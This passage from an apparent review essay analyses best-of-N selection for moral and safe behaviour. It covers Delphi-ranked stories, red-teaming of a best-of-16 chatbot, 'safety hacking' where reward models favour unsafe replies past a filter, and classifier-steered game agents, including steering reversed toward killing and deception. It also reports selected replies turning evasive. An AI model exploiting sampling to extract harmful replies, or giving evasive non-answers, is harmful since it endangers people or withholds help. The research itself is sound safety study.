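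The happy-ending shortcut is less of a worry here than in the classification tests, because all ten actions in the final round share one predicted consequence. A classifier therefore can't tell them apart by how well the story ends.

A second task suggests that refining a draft cannot always replace sampling more candidates. When the program had to write plausible consequences, choosing from ten candidates raised human ratings of plausibility from 0.77 to 0.84, while rewriting a single draft raised them only to 0.80.

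The raters had written many of the stories in the dataset, so their ratings and the classifier's reflected much the same idea of what breaks a norm. Almost all the contributors lived in the United States, and readers with other customs might have seen a smaller improvement.

### Stories ranked by Delphi (2021)

Delphi is a language model that answers descriptions of everyday conduct with short moral judgements such as "It's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowd workers. In one experiment they used it to rank the sentences of a story.

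A version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on five-sentence stories, received an opening sentence and wrote five candidates for the next one. Delphi read the story so far with each candidate and estimated how likely the whole was to be morally positive, neutral or negative. The score was

$$s = P(\text{positive}) - P(\text{negative})$$

The program added the highest-scoring candidate to the story and repeated the process until the story was complete. If several candidates scored above 0.999, it picked one at random to keep some variety. The method therefore uses best-of-5 four times per story, rather than choosing once among finished stories.

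Three people rated each of 100 stories for language quality and for five "prosocial" qualities. Four of these came from moral foundations theory, and the fifth was whether the characters ended up better or worse off. The comparison included two ordinary ways of generating text (greedy decoding and beam search) and a version of the reranker that used a sentiment classifier instead of Delphi.

| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Sanctity | Effect on characters | Language quality |
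|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 51.3 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 43.7 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Sentiment classifier | 39.3 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 51.0 | 64.2 |
| Beam search | 28.0 | 31.0 | 22.7 | 33.7 | 38.8 | 63.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 32.7 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 55.0 |

Delphi beat the strongest alternative on every prosocial quality, by 12% to 31% in relative terms, with no clear loss of language quality. Only two of these gains, in care and in the effect on characters, were statistically significant. With 100 stories, the other three could be due to chance.

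The sentiment classifier is a valuable control because moral stories tend to be cheerful. On the effect on characters, it achieved nearly half of Delphi's gain over beam search, so a good part of that improvement may come from happier plots. The examples show moral differences that sentiment misses. In a story about a boy called Javier who wants to play handball with the neighbours, the sentiment version has him win and enjoy making the other children jealous. In Delphi's version, he asks his parents' permission first, and they end up proud of him. Nobody rated stories built from randomly chosen candidates, a control that would have shown how much of the gain came from selection and how much from sampling instead of searching for the most probable text.

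Delphi's known errors also suggest how selection could go wrong with a larger pool. It rated practising drums as acceptable at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, an error close to random noise. It also rated genocide as wrong, but as "okay" when told it would create jobs. This second kind of error is more dangerous in a reranker, which could rank a candidate higher for giving a pleasant reason to do something terrible.

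### Attacks on a best-of-16 chatbot (2022)

Stories show whether a model can describe good conduct, but a chatbot also has to cope with people who want it to behave badly. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowd workers to make Anthropic's models produce offensive or harmful text. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which of four kinds of model they were talking to:

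- a plain language model with one example of a conversation in its prompt
- a model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- the same prompted model with selection, which the paper calls rejection sampling
- a model that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. In the version with selection, the program drew 16 replies from the prompted model and ranked them for harmlessness with a preference model, a kind of reward model. It then showed the attacker the top two. The attacker had to pick the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

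This test is harsher than ordinary best-of-16. If the attacker always ranked replies the same way as the preference model, the conversation would continue from the second-best of 16, which is at about the 88th percentile for harmlessness on average. The other models also produced two replies, but these were ordinary samples, and the worse of two is at about the 33rd percentile on average.

At every model size, attackers rated themselves least successful against the version with selection. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the ranking rather than the 14 examples in the prompt. Because the candidates came from that same prompted model, this tests selection more directly than the Sparrow results do.

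From reading conversations, Ganguli and colleagues observed that the selected replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive. They didn't report how often this happened. The preference model had learned from comparisons for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so adding helpfulness to the training data was not enough to prevent evasive replies. This drawback didn't show up in the ratings, because an attacker reports a failed attack whether the reply is evasive or a thoughtful refusal.

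Selection also left some harmful replies. In one published conversation, the best-of-16 model first answered a harmful question and became reluctant only as the requests grew worse. The preference model had an advantage because its training data came from earlier attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. A classifier not trained on such attacks might have protected the chatbot less well.

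The attackers' ratings are uncertain. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations for attack success, and their agreement with one another and with the attackers was fairly low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. The sample included no conversations with the best-of-16 version. Roughly 50 workers made about 80% of all attacks, but adjusting for each worker's skill and number of attacks did not change the main results.

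### A safety filter followed by a ranking (2026)

LaMDA first filters replies with a safety threshold, then ranks the remaining ones for quality. This is a natural way to avoid evasion, because the ranking can favour useful replies among the safe ones. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested a modern version of this design on prompts that request harmful content. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned reply passes the filter but is unsafe.

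They drew 256 replies to each of 714 test prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, removed the replies it classified as unsafe, and a reward model ranked the rest. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, then checked whether the top-ranked reply was safe. The percentages exclude cases in which the filter rejected every reply.

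| Reward model | Unsafe winners, N = 1 | Unsafe winners, N = 256 | No safe reply had passed | An unsafe reply outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns break down the N = 256 figure by cause and add up to it, apart from rounding. Both rows used the same candidates, filter and safety labels, so only the ranking can explain why extra draws made one system more dangerous and the other safer. A probable reason is that Beaver's developers trained it to score helpfulness separately from harmlessness, and the most helpful reply to a harmful request may be the one that complies.

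With Beaver, GPT-5 mini also rated the selected answers lower as the candidate pool grew, even though the reward model's own score rose. GPT-5 mini's ratings penalised both unsafe and unresponsive answers.

Wachi and colleagues use a toy example to show how large this effect can be. The filter correctly rejects 60% of candidates, and 97.5% of those it accepts are safe. But the reward model's errors are five times as large on the unsafe candidates, so these receive most of the very highest scores. About 2% of the returned outputs are unsafe with one draw, but almost all are unsafe with 8,192 draws.

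They also tested a cautious selection rule, which applies Huang and colleagues' pessimism to the replies that pass the filter. For any rule of this kind, let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of accepted replies and $C$ the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the replies it returns, compared with picking an accepted reply at random. The probability $P$ of returning an unsafe reply then satisfies

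$$|P - \kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

The limit doesn't depend on N, but it can be loose. With $\kappa = 9\%$ and $C = 2$, it allows unsafe replies up to 38% of the time. In the experiment, when Beaver ranked the replies, the cautious rule's unsafe rate was closer than plain selection's to that of a random accepted reply. With Skywork, the cautious rule returned more unsafe replies than plain best-of-256, 8.7% against 6.8%, because it made less use of a ranking that helped avoid them.

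This test is better controlled than the older dialogue study, but narrower. Every prompt was adversarial, and an imperfect classifier made the final judgments. The ranking also measured general quality rather than a moral value. Still, one practical lesson for developers is to check how the reward model ranks harmful replies that the safety filter misses.

### Text adventures with a conscience (2021)

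An agent chooses actions instead of replies, and each action affects the situations that follow. Researchers can test this easily in text-based games because people can label every action in advance.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the source code of 25 adventure games, most from the 1980s. The games often reward immoral actions, which made up 17% of the actions that earned points when experts played efficiently.

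The agent worked much like best-of-N. GPT-2 proposed actions, and a second model, which had learned by playing, estimated how many points each would eventually bring. A RoBERTa classifier then scored the immorality of each action, written as a short sentence such as "I steal the lamp." If the score exceeded a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the action's estimated value, which in effect banned it. This rule applied while the agent was learning to play, so the result combines the effects of selection and training.

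| Agent | Immorality per game | Percentage of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Classifier, with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Classifier, with a penalty in proportion to its score | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Correct moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |

The immorality score adds up the severity of the agent's harmful acts toward others, each rated from 1 to 3. Hendrycks and colleagues say in one passage that the classifier cut the score by 64%, but the figures in their results give a reduction of 39%. The score fell in 22 of the 25 games.

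Steering barely reduced the agents' progress, but this is less impressive than it seems because none of them got even 4% of the way through a game on average. They would seldom have reached the points where they had to steal to advance. Comparing the second and last rows is more informative. The classifier was right on only 63% of the harder questions in a test of moral judgement, and replacing it with correct labels removed nearly all the remaining harm. Better scoring would therefore have helped far more than a better way of using the score.

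In the third row, a penalty proportional to the classifier's score allowed more harm and slowed the agent down, apparently because small differences in the score were mostly noise. Reranking candidates by such a score would rely on the same small differences.

### Machiavellian agents

Alexander Pan and colleagues published a much larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It contains 134 text-based games with over 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player chooses from a short menu, and annotators have labelled the choices for points, harm to others, power-seeking, and ethical violations such as deception, stealing and killing.

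Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested a method they call test-time policy shaping on ten of the games. They started with one agent per game, trained by reinforcement learning to win points. Separate classifiers, trained on other games, scored each available choice for attributes such as killing. The program combined these scores with the agent's preferences at each choice, without retraining the agent.

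The method resembles best-of-N in that it uses a scorer to select from a pool of candidates, but here the game supplies the pool. The agent cannot draw more candidates, which rules out both the better coverage and the increased reward hacking that a larger N can bring. If every available action is harmful, the agent has to choose a harmful one.

For each attribute $k$, let $C_k(a)$ be the classifier's logit for action $a$. To avoid the attribute, the program sets $s_k = -1$, and to encourage it, $s_k = +1$. It converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax over the menu and averages them over the $n$ chosen attributes:

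$$P_{\text{attr}}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(s_k C_k(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(s_k C_k(a'))}$$

It then mixes the result with the agent's own probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attr}}(a)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent plays as before, and at $\alpha = 1$ the classifiers decide everything.

In one scene from the games, the player stands over a wounded man and can either break his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the agent gives the killing a probability of 80%, and the classifier's logits for killing are 3 for the first action and −3 for the second. The classifier alone would choose the killing only 0.25% of the time. The mixture chooses it 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 16% at $\alpha = 0.8$. Best-of-N would always take the action with the lower killing score. The mixture steers the agent much less strongly because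 it is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin before each move to decide whether to sample from the agent's distribution or the classifier's.

### What the agents gave up

The next table reports harmful acts relative to random play, which is set at 100. Points are a percentage of the total available. The columns for all violations and points are averages over separate agents, each steered away from one attribute. The last two columns cover killing and deception, and each shows the result for the agent steered away from that attribute.

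| Agent | All violations | Points | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 162 | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Shaped, α = 0.2 | 106 | 19.2 | 104 | 92 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 100 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 |
| Shaped, α = 0.8 | 96 | 13.0 | 74 | 71 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 95 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 106 | 27.7 | 102 | 98 |
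| Shaped with correct labels | 82 | 13.1 | 30 | 34 |

At half weight, the shaped agent's violations fell from 162 to 100, the result Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise. That equals the figure for an agent that picks at random, and the shaped agent won only a few more points than the random one. At full weight, it won no more points than the random agent and committed 5% fewer violations.

Pan and colleagues' agent with an artificial conscience provides a stricter comparison. It was trained with a penalty on actions that a classifier labeled harmful, much as in the older adventure games. It had about as many violations as the shaped agent at $\alpha = 0.2$ but won 27.7% of the points instead of 19.2%. Training was clearly better than shaping for reducing harm in general while still playing well.

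The coin-toss description helps explain why even a small weight lowers the score so much. At $\alpha = 0.2$, there is only an 11% chance that the agent makes all of its first ten moves itself. A single move chosen by the classifier can take the agent off the route it learned and into scenes where its experience is less useful. An agent that trains under the penalty can learn which harmless routes lead to points.

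Shaping looks much better than the artificial conscience on the attribute it targets. At full weight, shaping reduced killing from 162 to 50 and deception from 142 to 65, while the artificial conscience left both near 100. Someone who urgently wants to prevent one kind of act and doesn't mind a weak player could reasonably prefer shaping. But the results varied greatly between games, and with only ten games, the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

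Targeting one attribute also affects the others. Across the experiments, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the menus. Killing and physical harm rose and fell together. Since the formula averages over attributes, targeting all ten violations gives each a tenth of the classifiers' weight, so a strong warning about one has little effect. Sparrow's long list of rules has the same problem.

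Using correct labels reduced harm further but hardly raised the agent's score, so classifier errors don't explain most of the lost points. Choosing the least harmful action at each step is a poor way to win a game, even when the labels are correct.

### When the harmful act is rare

The classifiers were right 89% of the time on average, but this figure means little because harmful acts were so rare. Killing and trespassing each had about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. Mujtaba and colleagues trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which made the classifiers prone to flagging harmless ones. The killing classifier caught 94% of killings, but its reported F1 of 0.20 implies that only about one in nine of its flags was correct. For unfair treatment, roughly one in 75 was correct.

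For this use, failing to flag a killing is the more serious mistake because it corresponds to accepting a bad candidate, while a false alarm only moves probability from one harmless action to another. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore argue that catching violations matters more than avoiding false alarms. This holds for safety, but false alarms still push the agent away from useful moves. Steering was also weaker where the classifier was weakest, as with fairness.

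The same study also tested plain prompting. Llama 2 7B, without any training on the games, committed 104 violations on the same scale, and 97 when its instructions told it to be kind and honest and not to seek power. It won between 12% and 13% of the points either way. The violation count with the moral instruction was close to that with the strongest shaping, although both agents played about as well as chance. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and an agent built on a current model would play far better, so the trade-off between points and harm could be quite different.

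### What counted as success

These studies all report that selection worked, at least under some conditions, but they didn't measure the same thing.

| Study | What scored the candidates | What judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emelin and colleagues | Classifier trained on Moral Stories | People's ratings of a described action |
| Jiang and colleagues | Delphi | People's ratings of a story |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Preference model | Attackers' ratings, and the same preference model |
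| Wachi and colleagues | Safety filter and reward model | A different safety classifier |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Morality classifier | Labels in the games' code |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | One classifier per attribute | Experts' labels for the games' scenes |

A high rating for a story means that people found its characters' conduct good. It doesn't show that the model would give good advice, let alone act well. A failed attack means that the chatbot didn't say what the attacker wanted, but its reply may still have been useless. The games come closest to measuring conduct, because the agent makes choices that change the fictional world. But those choices are short, prewritten and often melodramatic, while a real agent may do harm through a detail that nobody has labelled.

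The weakest evidence comes from judging the outcome with the same classifier that selected it. If a classifier's scores are pure noise, the best of 16 candidates will still score about 1.8 standard deviations above average, so the scores would show a large improvement even though the method achieved nothing. A second classifier removes this effect only if its errors are independent of the first's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second classifier's scores will still show half of the false gain. Two reward models built on the same base model, or trained on the same annotators' choices, could easily have errors that correlated.

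Ganguli and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew. This trend appears in scores from the same preference model that supplied the training rewards, but the attackers' own ratings show no clear trend with size. At 52 billion parameters, the trained model and the best-of-16 version were equally harmless by the preference model's scores, yet attackers found the best-of-16 version harder to attack. The attackers' ratings are noisy, so a real trend may not show up in them, but the preference model's scores can't establish one alone. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models should be expected to score highly.

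The finding that selection made attacks harder is more reliable than the TU Delft study's results, because the attackers' ratings support it independently. In the TU Delft study, the same toxicity detector supplied both the scores used for selection and the measure of error.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by using a judge that plays no part in selection. For a moral value, that usually means having people compare selected replies with random ones from the same pool, without telling them which is which.

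### Steering toward harm

Selection can also steer a model toward a harmful target, as both Adams et al. and Slanina warned, and two of these studies tested how well this works.

In the Moral Stories experiment, choosing from ten candidates raised the fit from 0.62 to 0.80 when the target was an action that breaks the norm. This was a gain of 18 points, compared with 17 for moral targets. The fit started lower for immoral actions, which Emelin and colleagues attribute to the model having learned mostly from text in which people follow the rules. They warn that someone could use their dataset to train agents that break norms on purpose.

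In the MACHIAVELLI games, Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the direction for the agents with an artificial conscience, changing $s_k$ from −1 to +1, to see whether shaping could undo the effects of their training. At $\alpha = 0.8$, killing rose from 102 to 163, the level of the agents trained only for points, and deception rose from 98 to 162, which is above theirs. Points fell from 27.7 to 14.6, so the reversed agents did more harm without earning the high scores of the agents trained only for points.

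The classifiers' accuracy limited how well the reversal worked. Steering toward unfair treatment reduced it, from 121 to 108, probably because the fairness classifier was wrong a third of the time. Steering the agents trained for points toward killing also reduced killing, from 162 to 144, because every move the classifier chose replaced one by an agent that had already learned that violence earned points.

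Mujtaba and colleagues present reversibility partly as an advantage, because a developer may need to correct an agent that was trained into the wrong values. In their experiments, the menu always included the harmful action. A language model that almost never complies with dangerous requests gives an attacker few harmful replies to select from. If a model complies once in ten replies, 64 draws will almost always include a harmful one for the classifier to find.
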